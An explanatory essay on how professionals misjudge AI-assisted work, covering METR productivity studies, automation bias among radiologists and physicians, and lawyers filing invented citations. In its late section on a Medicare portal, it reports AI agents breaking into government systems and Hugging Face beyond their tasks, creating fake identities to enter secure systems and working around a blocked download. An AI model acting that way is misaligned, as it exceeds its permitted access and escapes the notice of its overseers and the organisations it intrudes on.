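Experienced programmers have also overrated their AI-assisted work, even when doing their own jobs. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited 16 developers for *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The developers had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether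 they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The measured slowdown is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. But even if it was only 2%, the developers were wrong to think the tools sped them up, and weeks of using the tools had barely changed that belief.

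The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Of the evidence here, this comes closest to showing that people can doubt a tool's output and still overrate what they achieve with it. Rejecting bad suggestions protected the quality of the code but took time that the developers don't seem to have counted properly. Some said using AI was less effort, so they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, although Becker and colleagues found the evidence for this unclear.

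The developers were otherwise good judges of their tasks. Their forecasts of how long each one would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. The effect of AI was harder to judge because no developer did the same task both with and without it. Each developer completed about 15 tasks, which took from minutes to hours. A 19% difference between two such small, varied sets of tasks is almost impossible to see without pooling all the developers' time records.

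Outsiders who knew more about AI made the same mistake. Becker and colleagues asked 54 machine learning experts and 34 economists for predictions, and on average the experts expected AI to cut the developers' time by 38% and the economists by 39%. The developers' own predictions were closer to the truth even before the experiment began, so knowing their own projects is a likelier reason than anything they learned from using AI during it. AI slowed developers who had used Cursor before about as much as it slowed the rest.

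The setting was unusual because the projects were large, mature and demanding, and the developers already knew them very well, which left less for an AI to add. A programmer building something small in an unfamiliar language could have gained a lot from the same tools.

### What has changed since 2025

The slowdown found in the first study has probably become a speedup. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

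METR considers these figures weak evidence and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. Lower pay, at $50 an hour instead of $150, may have put off others. The experiment therefore probably missed the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

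If 18% is about right for the returning developers, their mistaken belief from early 2025 has since become roughly true because the tools improved. A professional whose confidence in her AI-assisted work is justified today may have been equally confident when it wasn't, so her confidence alone is no evidence that she can tell when it is justified.

METR did not publish a new comparison of belief and measurement with these results, so it is unclear whether the gap has narrowed. The only newer evidence is about beliefs. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. When asked how much more valuable their work was, respondents gave medians of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

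Professionals can also overrate their AI-assisted work by mistaking speed for value. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart of her data in one hour instead of six. If she would never have spent six hours on it, because it hardly matters to the project, she has gained much less than five hours' worth of work, even though the sixfold speedup is real.

In METR's survey, people who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. Those reports may be accurate, since people who gain most from AI have the most reason to keep using it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the 2025 result may have made them more realistic or too pessimistic, or their work may suit AI less. METR looked closely at seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them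 and was confident that both had overstated the increase.

These figures don't establish how much people exaggerate on average. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and as of May 2026 it knew of only one study, the 2025 experiment, that had compared what people believed with what was measured for the same people. The figures also concern speed rather than risk, but missed errors are harder to measure than time, so there is little reason to expect people to judge missed errors more accurately.

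### Why people who know less can be keener on AI

The results on self-rated knowledge seem to conflict with *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). In seven studies, they found that people with less AI knowledge were generally more willing to use AI or have it do tasks. Six of the studies measured knowledge with a multiple-choice test, and the other compared countries. The result surprises most people. All 36 executives Tully and colleagues asked at a European insurer said they would target AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

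The researchers' explanation is that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. When it writes a love poem, someone with little AI knowledge may feel awe at a machine that seems to have feelings, while someone with more knowledge sees patterns learned from text. Awe makes people want to use AI even if they don't think it is reliable or safe. In a study of 1,000 people, those with less knowledge rated AI as less capable and feared its effect on humanity more.

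The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment with 1,006 people, in which the link between knowledge of AI and receptivity to it depended on the task. People who knew less were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as writing an opinion piece, while people who knew more were keener on it for tasks such as checking facts. Other evidence is less consistent. In a representative US sample, seeing AI as magical accounted for only about 10% to 30% of the link. Tully and colleagues didn't teach anyone about AI, so they can't show that learning about it reduces awe.

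The link is also weaker for chatbots than for other AI products. Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the only one of Tully and colleagues' studies that asked its participants, 401 people, which AI tools they had used. For tools such as image generators and health apps, each additional standard deviation of AI knowledge was associated with 32% lower odds of having used the tool in the past six months. For writing assistants such as ChatGPT, there was no significant link after adjusting for demographics, although there was one with the original study's adjustments. People with less knowledge may mainly have tried more kinds of AI.

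### How knowledge can reduce awe and raise confidence

The findings of Tully and colleagues are compatible with those of Fernandes and colleagues. Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge of AI, while Fernandes and colleagues asked people to rate their own. These two measures may barely correlate, so the "knowledgeable" people in one study need not resemble those in the other. The tasks also differed. Fernandes and colleagues used logic problems, which don't seem to need distinctly human qualities, and Tully and colleagues found that people who knew more were keener on AI for tasks of that kind.

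Knowledge of AI could make the same people trust the tool less and their own results more, even on the same task. Neither team measured both, so this is only a possibility. The formula for finished work shows how it could happen. A manager who learns how language models work and where they fail might become more sceptical of the chatbot but more confident in her finished work, because she believes she can now spot most of the chatbot's mistakes.

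| | Chatbot's answers that are right | Chatbot's errors she corrects | Finished answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she believed at first | 90% | 20% | 92% |
| What she believes after learning about AI | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| The truth throughout | 70% | 20% | 76% |

The professional now judges the chatbot more accurately but her own work less accurately. If her employer asked only how much she trusts AI, her answer would make her seem to have become more careful.

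## Professional expertise: evidence from clinicians and lawyers

Recognising a wrong answer takes skill in the task itself. A manager who knows how chatbots fail may still miss a mistake in the summary of a pension scheme because she doesn't understand pensions. The West Point cadets may also have resisted wrong advice mainly because they were good at identifying aircraft. If domain expertise protects people from AI errors but hands-on familiarity doesn't, a hospital or law firm should worry more about how well its staff can work without AI than about how long they have used it.

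Most of the evidence concerns doctors and lawyers, and the two groups are hard to compare. Researchers have planted errors in the AI advice they gave doctors, so they know how many of those errors the doctors missed. For lawyers, the main source is court decisions, which cover only the errors that somebody noticed.

### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram appeared with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The system did not exist, and the researchers chose which suggestions were correct. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

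| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists still rated only about five of the 12 mammograms correctly, compared with about two for the inexperienced ones. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that the experienced radiologists' errors surprised him, because he had expected wrong suggestions to mislead mainly people with less experience.

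The radiologists didn't just copy the suggestions, though. When a suggestion was right, all three groups still rejected it and gave a wrong rating nearly one time in five. More experienced radiologists were better at resisting bad advice but hardly any better at using good advice.

The sizes of these effects probably don't carry over to hospitals. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40 and that no patient depended on the ratings. The ten correct suggestions at the start also encouraged trust that the system didn't deserve. The study compared readings made with right and wrong suggestions but included none made without suggestions, so part of each drop may be the loss of useful help rather than harm from bad advice.

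In ordinary use, the advantage of experience would be much harder to see. If each group kept the accuracy in the table and the system were wrong 2% of the time, inexperienced radiologists would rate 78.5% of mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 81.6%. A department looking only at overall results might conclude that juniors with AI were nearly as good as its senior staff. To find out how much the juniors depended on the system, it would have to look separately at the cases the system got wrong.

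### Residents before and after specialist training

In a newer study, expertise gave much stronger protection. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Ten were in their first three years of residency. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate that was off by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

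| Residents | Right management with a sensible estimate | Right management with a misleading estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

For the cancers, early-stage residents chose the right next step 92% of the time when the AI's estimate was sensible and 48% when it was misleading. Median confidence in the AI's estimate fell from 5 out of 5 to 1 among advanced residents when it was misleading, but only from 4 to 3 among early-stage residents. Advanced residents had about a tenth of the early-stage residents' odds of giving the AI's wrong answer.

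Surprisingly, residents with four or five years of training did better here than very experienced radiologists did in the study by Dratsch and colleagues. One likely reason is that these residents read a description of each image instead of the image itself. Someone who has learned what "irregular mass with spiculated margins" means can see at once that a low risk estimate doesn't fit. On a real mammogram, she would first have to see the mass and judge its margins, and a suggestion can affect both steps. The errors were also large, and there was no run of correct estimates beforehand to build trust.

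The study is small, with ten residents in each group and 75 answers behind each percentage. ChatGPT wrote the cases, and two radiologists decided the right answers. There was again no condition without AI, so early-stage residents who would have made the same mistake unaided count as showing automation bias. Some of them would have, since early-stage residents put only 57.3% of cases in the right BI-RADS group even when shown a sensible estimate.

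The effect runs in the same direction in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable in both conditions. With 30 readings per group in each condition, this is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the other two studies.

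### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI knowledge protects doctors from automation bias. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to work through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

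| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages include the three cases without planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the flawed cases, compared with about 90% in the other group. So the errors substantially reduced accuracy, but the physicians still reached the right diagnosis in most of the flawed cases. Some of them may not have seen the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

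The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make these physicians immune to flawed AI advice. It can't show that the training was useless because, as Sánchez notes, there was no untrained group for comparison, and untrained physicians might have scored 73% or 60%. The trial also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

Other studies suggest that bad advice does make clinicians less accurate than they would be alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the level without AI. The source of the advice may matter little. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was labelled as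 coming from an AI or from a human expert. This suggests that the problem is more the general difficulty of judging advice when one is unsure than misplaced faith in machines.

Skilled people also ignore good advice. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have prompted it badly or dismissed suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial didn't measure which.

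Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested 231 Turkish emergency physicians on chest X-rays, some of which showed a collapsed lung. In 339 answers on the subtle cases, the physicians at first saw no collapse. After a correct AI alert, they ordered a scan in 211 of these but not in the other 128. The study included no wrong alerts, so it doesn't show how the same physicians would have handled one. But it does show why a blanket rule to distrust AI would also harm patients.

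### Cancers that the AI didn't mark

In the experiments so far, the AI gave doctors a wrong answer that they could see and reject. The experiments did not test what doctors do when the AI misses something, which leaves no wrong answer on the screen for them to notice.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first interpreted 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they interpreted the same cases with Lunit, a commercial AI product. Lunit had missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median sensitivity on these 14 (the share of cancers each reader found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

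Unlike the studies with simulated advice, this one shows how well the same people could do without AI. They could find most of these cancers on their own but found far fewer with AI.

It is less clear why sensitivity fell. The readers' eyes stopped on the images slightly less often (0.44 times a second compared with 0.47), but this change was small next to the fall in sensitivity. They may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the AI hadn't marked it. But in the 14 cases where Lunit had marked something harmless, the readers became better at dismissing it (specificity rose from 21% to 39%). Lower sensitivity and higher specificity would both follow if the readers had become less inclined to call anything suspicious in the second round.

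Taib and colleagues deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, so the results don't mean that AI makes screening worse. Suppose an AI marks 900 of every 1,000 cancers. Among the other 100, readers like these would find 32 fewer than they would alone. They would still find more cancers overall if, among the 900, the marks helped them find more than 32 that they would otherwise have missed. In the Swedish screening trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI. A radiologist can therefore be right to trust such a system overall and still be worse at finding the cancers it misses.

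### False citations

Invented court cases should be among the easiest AI errors to prevent. Lawyers have heard about the problem for years, anyone can look up a citation in a minute or two, and courts punish lawyers who fail to check. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, traces the problem to 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers whose brief was full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. At the time, the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

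His post was about a database of the same name kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris. The database listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal technology company. Around April, Charlotin had listed 1,352 cases.

Three American cases from 2026 show how such errors get through. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, which a California appeals court decided in July, the lawyer's office required someone to verify all AI output. According to Reason, a magazine that printed much of the decision, the lawyer added quotations from an AI tool to his brief during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to check them. She thought he had already checked them, so nobody did. The court fined him $1,500 and said that a check by the paralegal would not have been enough, because a lawyer must personally read the cases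 he relies on.

The court also thought his own experience should have made him suspicious. The quotations supported exactly the point he wanted to make, and one supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier. Yet he hadn't found them when he researched the same issue for the trial court. A lawyer who knows a field well is well placed to notice a suspiciously convenient citation, but only if she stops to think about it.

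In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi case, lawyers on both sides cited a total of six invented precedents. i24NEWS's *Courtroom 'hallucinations'* (2026) reports that the judge fined them and removed them from the case. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, reported in June that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, had been caught citing fake cases and, despite this clear feedback from the court, filed a corrected brief with more of them.

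Judges have made the same mistake. Federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey withdrew faulty rulings. They explained in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025 that a law clerk and an intern had used AI tools, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Anyone could have caught these false citations by typing the case names into a free database, which takes no legal skill. The errors therefore strongly suggest that expertise doesn't help people who don't check, but they are poor evidence about whether domain expertise helps people recognise AI errors.

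### Why a lawyer might not look

Skipping the check can seem sensible to a lawyer who trusts her tool. Suppose a brief cites 20 cases, looking each one up takes two minutes, and her time is worth $300 an hour. Checking the brief then costs $200. If the tool invents one citation in 1,000, the chance that the brief contains at least one is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2%

A 2% chance of a $1,500 fine has an expected cost of only $30, so a lawyer who cared only about the fine wouldn't check. Checking is worthwhile if a false citation would cost her more than about $10,000 in total, which it easily could once she counts lost clients, removal from the case and damage to her reputation with other judges.

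Whether checking pays depends heavily on the lawyer's estimate of the tool's error rate. If the tool invents one citation in 100, the brief has an 18% chance of containing a false one, and checking pays if an error would cost more than about $1,100 in total. A lawyer who has seen a long run of real citations may put the rate ten times too low and stop checking because she reasonably thinks it isn't worthwhile.

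The consequences are also milder than one would expect from the headlines. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer who was fined $1,000 and required to take a three-hour course on using AI, but still won part of his motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they are right on the merits.

### What a count of sanctions leaves out

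A list of 2,184 cases shows that false citations keep reaching the courts. It doesn't show how often lawyers who use AI file them. Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, is clear about this: the database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. It doesn't track every false citation or every use of AI in a filing. Roughly,

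listed cases = filings that used AI × share with a false citation × share that a court noticed and wrote about

The database shows how many cases were recorded, but nobody knows how many filings involve AI, what share of those contain a false citation, or what share of the false citations courts write about. Suppose that in one year lawyers use AI for 100,000 filings, 2% of which contain a false citation, and courts write about one in five of those. The database gains 400 cases. If the next year lawyers use AI for 400,000 filings, only 1% contain a false citation, and courts again write about one in five, it gains 800. The number of new cases doubles even though the error rate has halved, whether because lawyers were more careful or because their tools improved.

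AI use has grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Opponents and judges have also learned to look for invented cases, which would raise the number found even if lawyers filed no more of them. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached a hundred cases in October only by including suspected ones.

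The count is just as unhelpful for comparing experts with novices. Hicks notes that most of the listed cases involve people representing themselves, but judging whether legal training protects against mistakes would require the number of AI-assisted filings from each group. The database omits lawyers who check everything, as well as those who don't check but have been lucky.

### Errors that a lookup won't catch

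A brief can also cite a real case for the opposite of what the court held, or cite one that a later court overruled. Only someone who can read a judgment will notice these errors, so legal skill should matter much more here than in detecting invented cases.

Such errors were common in the first specialised research tools. Magesh and colleagues tested several leading products in 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, figures that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes. The products retrieved real documents before answering, which their makers had advertised as a way to prevent invented cases. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it, so a lawyer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed many of these errors.

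The rates are out of date because suppliers have since replaced the underlying models several times. The problem persists, however, and UNC Law Library cites a 2026 federal appeals decision, *United States v. Farris*, as an example.

The choice of tool can matter as well as the user's skill. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with o1-preview, an OpenAI model, with Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources, or without AI. Both tools made students faster on most tasks. Students who used o1-preview handed in some invented material, while those who used Vincent AI handed in very little, about the same as those without AI. All the participants were students, so the experiment doesn't show whether experienced lawyers would have caught more of the invented material.

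### Not seeing an error and not looking for it

Both failures reduce the share of a tool's errors that a professional corrects, which is roughly

share corrected = share she examines properly × share she recognises when she does

Suppose a junior doctor properly examines 90% of an AI tool's errors and recognises 30% of those, so she corrects 27% overall. A senior colleague examines only 30% but recognises 90% of those, so he also corrects 27%. By this measure they are equally unsafe. More clinical training could raise the junior's rate to 90% at most, but the senior's only to 30%. Having him examine everything would raise his rate to 90%.

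The studies differ in whether they mostly show a lack of skill or a failure to check. The early-stage residents seem to have lacked skill, since they misclassified many cases even when the AI was right. The lawyers whose citations were false hadn't checked them. The NHS readers are harder to classify, because they could find most of the cancers, but the eye-tracking doesn't establish that they failed to look at them.

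Neither Dratsch and colleagues nor Qazi and colleagues tested people on the same cases without AI, so they can't separate a lack of skill from a lack of attention. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gives a hint about physicians like those in Qazi's study. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on cases with planted errors, and those who saw ChatGPT's average accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation scored 7.6 points higher. The ratings taught them no medicine, so they must already have had some of the skill they needed. But a red light is also evidence that the answer is wrong, so closer attention doesn't explain the whole gain.

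Researchers quoted in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own view, although their medical skill was the same either way.

Clinicians who use AI may become worse at spotting abnormalities without it. Sánchez reviews a Polish study of 19 experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without AI, they found at least one such growth 28.4% of the time in the three months before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time in the three months afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so different patients or a busier season could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, hands-on familiarity with AI can erode the expertise professionals need to use it safely.

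### Skill, cost, feedback and time

Whether an expert catches an error depends on the task at least as much as on the profession.

| Task | Skill needed to recognise an error | What a proper check takes | When the truth comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a cancer the AI didn't mark | High | Reading the whole image as if there were no AI | Months or years later |
| Judging a chatbot's diagnosis | High | Nearly as much thought as making the diagnosis | Days later, or never |
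| Checking that a cited case exists | Almost none | A minute or two | Weeks later, if an opponent or judge looks |
| Checking that a real case supports the argument | High | Reading the case | At the ruling, or never |

The effort of checking AI advice helps to explain why doctors follow it when it is wrong. Sánchez suggests that AI helps most where the doctor can check it easily, for instance by looking at a marked spot on an image. This is a hypothesis, but *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to AI more as its output gets harder to verify. The effort of checking can't explain lawyers' false citations, which are easy to check. More likely causes are time pressure, confusion over who should check, and a belief that the tool no longer invents cases.

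Both professions are short of time. In the study by Taib and colleagues, readers took about 25 seconds over a case with no AI marks and 34 seconds over one with four or more, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. That is too little time to think hard about whether to trust an AI, so a radiologist relies on habits she has already formed. A lawyer usually has days and can choose when to check, although the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* was writing between court sessions.

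Lawyers get better feedback than radiologists in one respect, because opposing counsel is paid to find their mistakes. Further tests will show within weeks that a radiologist called a woman back unnecessarily, but a missed cancer may take years to appear. Taib and colleagues relied on three years of follow-up to confirm which of their test cases were free of cancer. Missed cancers are also rare. In the Swedish trial, 1.55 women in every 1,000 screened with AI developed a cancer between screenings, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year might have about eight such cases to learn from, and in some of those no cancer was visible at the time of screening.

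With so little feedback, even experts can use a poor tool for years without realizing it is poor. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Sánchez recounts that when researchers finally checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The doctors and nurses who used it knew sepsis well and must have noticed many of the false alarms. But they saw one patient at a time, and when no alert sounded, the screen looked the same whether or not the model had missed a case.

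## From personal use to judgements about AI's wider risks

The doctors and nurses who used the Epic Sepsis Model worked in the hospitals where it failed, but governments and employers also ask professionals about risks much further from their own work. An official who uses a chatbot every day may have to write rules for AI agents in hospitals, or advise a minister on how AI will affect jobs.

She may well reason like this:

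1. I have used these tools a great deal.
2. Use reveals how they fail.
3. The failures I meet resemble those that matter for policy.
4. So my sense of the risk is reliable.

Few people would state this argument so bluntly, but a similar one underlies the complaint that politicians can't regulate AI if they don't use it. All three premises hold for some risks, but for many others at least one is false, usually the claim that the failures she encounters resemble the ones that matter.

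### "I have used these tools a great deal"

An official who sends a chatbot ten requests every working day makes about 2,500 a year and will know the product far better than a colleague who has only watched a demonstration. But most of those requests probably concern three or four kinds of task, and they may all go to one chatbot. She can't learn from using a chatbot how an agent behaves when nobody is watching each step.

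In her defence, many office workers use AI for the same things she does, such as summarising and drafting. Her 2,500 requests are directly relevant to, for example, whether civil servants should be allowed to summarise consultation responses with a chatbot.

### "Use reveals how they fail"

Using an AI tool shows a professional only the failures she notices. People who get no feedback, like some of those Jones and colleagues studied, may keep following an assistant that is always wrong.

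She can still learn a lot from a single failure. Suppose she asks about a regulation she drafted herself, and the chatbot confidently describes a clause that doesn't exist. That one case shows her that the tool can invent things and that a confident tone doesn't guarantee a correct answer. She could have learned the same from a briefing, but she might not have taken it as seriously.

A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a case learns that this can happen, but not how often. Similarly, one good answer disproves the belief that AI can't do a task, but it doesn't show that AI does the task dependably. Some policy questions only require knowing what AI can do. For example, a court deciding whether to make lawyers certify their citations needs to know that chatbots invent cases. But to decide how many clerks to hire to check filings, the court needs to know how often chatbots do this, and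 no single lawyer's experience can show that.

### "The failures I meet resemble those that matter for policy"

A professional's own honest use of AI is poor evidence of how other people might misuse it. She doesn't ask for forged invoices, so she never sees how convincing they would be. Spending ten minutes asking a chatbot to write a scam aimed at herself might teach her more than a briefing would. But a chatbot that refuses her may not refuse someone who spends a week rewording the request, and she can't find out how many people are trying. Her good experiences may even be a reason for concern, since a tool that writes fluent, well-researched letters for her could write them for a fraudster.

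Other harms are visible only across many outputs that each look fine. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their qualified applicants. If they decide independently, a qualified person who applies to all ten has about a 0.1% chance of being rejected by all of them. If all ten use the same AI tool and it ranks people the same way every time, the chance is 50%. In both cases, each hiring manager sees a reasonable shortlist.

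Users see some of these wider harms on a small scale in themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a survey of US adults in which 51% of people who used large language models felt at least sometimes that they were being lazy or taking shortcuts. In answer to a separate question, 39% said they were growing too dependent on the answers. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an Israeli lawyer who saves time by using AI to review contracts worried about losing the ability to read unaided. This is first-hand evidence about what AI may do to a profession, and incident reports are unlikely to contain it. But the lawyer would still need to know whether colleagues are affected in the same way before making a judgement about the whole profession.

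### An agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI model researching Australian healthcare costs got into parts of a government website that the government says were not public. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, the model found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without a private account or password. It reached four government systems in all.

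Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports differing accounts of what the model did in the portal. OpenAI says the model accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Both sides say there is no evidence that it accessed patients' records.

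Officials cannot learn about such intrusions by using a chatbot, since even the developer running the agents can miss them. OpenAI found this one only in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and notified the government on 10 September. It was doing that review because of another incident, in which one of its agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI did not notice that break-in for a week.

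Deliberate testing uncovers some of these problems. Cai reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* that Britain's AI Security Institute, while testing the two companies' models, caught an agent creating fake online identities to get into secure systems.

Experience with agents helps officials understand such reports. An official who has watched a coding agent try five ways around a blocked download has seen a harmless version of what may have happened on the Medicare site, where the model also had an ordinary task. She will probably find the report believable, while a colleague who thinks AI only answers questions may dismiss it. But she won't know how far an agent with more freedom would go. An expert quoted by the science news service Scimex after one such break-in pointed out that the danger had developed through a sequence of actions, and that the same system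 may behave very differently with other tools, access, time or safeguards.

### Systems that don't exist yet

Nobody can use a future AI system, so users have to extrapolate from current ones. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, call AI underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory. Someone who judges AI only by daily use will miss that trajectory.

People who have used several generations of a tool have at least seen it improve. In METR's survey of technical workers, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. They forecast 2.5 times for March 2027, a smaller rise than in the previous year. They may be right, but a trend in usefulness is only loosely connected with a trend in danger.

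A user's experience is closest to the policy question when the question is about her own job. One worry about advanced AI is that it could automate research, including research on AI itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's argument that this risk was very low for its model Claude Opus 4.6 because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, since most of the tests had become too easy for the model. Staff who use the model for research are well placed to judge whether it could replace a junior colleague. But 16 is a very small sample, the staff were judging their employer's product, and the developers in METR's 2025 experiment misjudged AI's effect on their own work.

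### "So my sense of the risk is reliable"

Even someone who knew exactly how often AI fails in her own work would need more than that to judge a risk to society. For each kind of failure,

expected harm = number of uses × share that fail × average harm per failure

The official's experience helps her judge mostly what share of uses fail, and only for her kinds of task. The total number of uses can completely change the size of the risk. A failure that happens once in ten million uses will almost certainly never happen to her, but if a million people each use the tool 2,500 times a year, it will happen about 250 times a year.

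Her view may still be right. People who use AI a lot often also read about it and discuss it with colleagues, and her sense of the risk may come more from that than from her own 2,500 requests. She would be making a mistake only if she treated those requests as a reason to skip the reading.

### What non-users get wrong

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school and one of the researchers behind the Boston Consulting Group experiment, advises readers of his book *Co-Intelligence* (2024) to try AI on everything they do, unless there is a legal or ethical barrier. He argues that AI comes without a manual and its strengths and weaknesses are hard to guess, so people have to discover them task by task. Someone who knows a job well is best placed to do this for that job.

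People who don't use AI still have beliefs about it, which they get from news coverage that favours spectacular cases or from one attempt with a model that has since been replaced. For example, a legislator who thinks AI is a chatbot that can only produce text may spend months on a bill about labelling AI-written articles and leave out agents that send emails and spend money. An hour of using an agent would show her that AI can do more than produce text.

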